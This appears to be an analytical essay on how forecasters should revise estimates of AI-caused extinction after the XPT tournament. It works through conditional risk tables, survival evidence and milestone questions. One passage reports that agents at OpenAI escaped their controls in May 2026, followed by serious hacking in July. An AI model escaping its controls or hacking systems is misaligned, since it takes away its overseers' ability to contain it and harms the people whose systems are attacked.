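A forecaster who gave a low estimate because AGI seemed far away should now give a higher one. How much higher depends on what they expect to happen after AGI arrives. Consider an invented forecaster who in 2022 gave AGI by 2070 a 22.5% chance, the figure implied by the XPT superforecasters' answers. The forecaster thought that if AGI came, there was a 95% chance that institutions would contain its early failures, which would leave a 0.2% risk of extinction by 2100. There was a 5% chance that institutions would fail, which would raise the risk to 16%. Given AGI, the overall risk was

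0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16% ≈ 1%

This matches the superforecasters' median in the XPT follow-up. The table shows how the forecaster's unconditional estimate changes with each belief, excluding any risk without AGI.

| Chance that institutions fail, given AGI | AGI by 2070: 22.5% | AGI by 2070: 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22% | 0.94% |
| 30% | 1.1% | 4.7% |

If a forecaster learns that AGI is very likely, the estimate rises about fourfold but stays below 1%. Losing confidence in institutions raises it slightly more, and the two changes together raise it about 21-fold. A forecaster can therefore keep a low estimate after being wrong only about the speed of AI, but not after being wrong about institutions too.

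Faster progress does affect the conditional estimate in one way, by leaving more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction, given AGI by 2070, at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. If they assumed AGI would arrive in 2070 itself, those figures cover 30 and 130 years of risk. AGI in 2030 would mean 70 years of risk by 2100, and a straight line between the two figures gives about 1.8% for that period. The real increase should be smaller, since some of them must have been imagining AGI before 2070.

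It is harder to judge whether forecasters were also wrong about society. They correctly predicted that AI would have little effect on GDP and jobs so far, and they expected clean technology to spread faster than it did, so there is no general sign that they underestimate how quickly the physical economy changes. Sceptics expect people to act on early warnings, which also fits Anthropic's response to Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking ability. The company started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to prevent a cybersecurity crisis.

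The incidents at OpenAI fit that expectation less well. Agents began to escape their controls in May and the serious hacking came in July, so a visible early failure did not prevent a worse one. Nothing close to a mass-casualty event followed, though. These incidents test only how institutions handle systems they can still shut down. They should reduce confidence that companies will notice and fix problems promptly, but they can't show whether the chance of failure with much more capable AI is 5% or 30%.

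The resolved forecasts provide little evidence for or against some of the sceptics' other reasons. An AI's gold medal in mathematics has no bearing on whether people in the Sahara would survive an attack, and it is weak evidence about whether an AI would want to attack them.

### Years without a catastrophe

Survival even to 2100 would be only weak evidence for a low estimate, and survival so far is much weaker evidence. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4% and another puts it at 3%, close to the XPT's medians for superforecasters and AI experts, and each spreads the risk evenly over the 78 years from 2022. The first gives humanity a 99.98% chance of surviving the first four years, and the second gives it 99.84%. Survival to 2026 therefore favours the lower forecast by a ratio of 1.0014 to 1. A person who thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right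 would now give the lower one a 50.03% chance.

The real effect is probably smaller still, because neither group spread its risk evenly over time. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, and worried forecasters mostly expect danger only once AI is much more capable. A year without a catastrophe in 2026 doesn't disprove a prediction of one in the 2040s.

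By contrast, the Olympiad result alone favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by 3.7 to 1. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would now put 79% on the experts'. This is much stronger evidence about which group is right than 78 years of survival would be, but it bears only on how fast AI improves.

The XPT's next questions resolve in 2030 and have the same limit. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the experts gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away to find out which kinds of forecaster deserve more weight. These tournaments would give much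 faster feedback about the arrival of AGI, but a forecaster could predict every milestone correctly and still be wrong about what happens afterwards.
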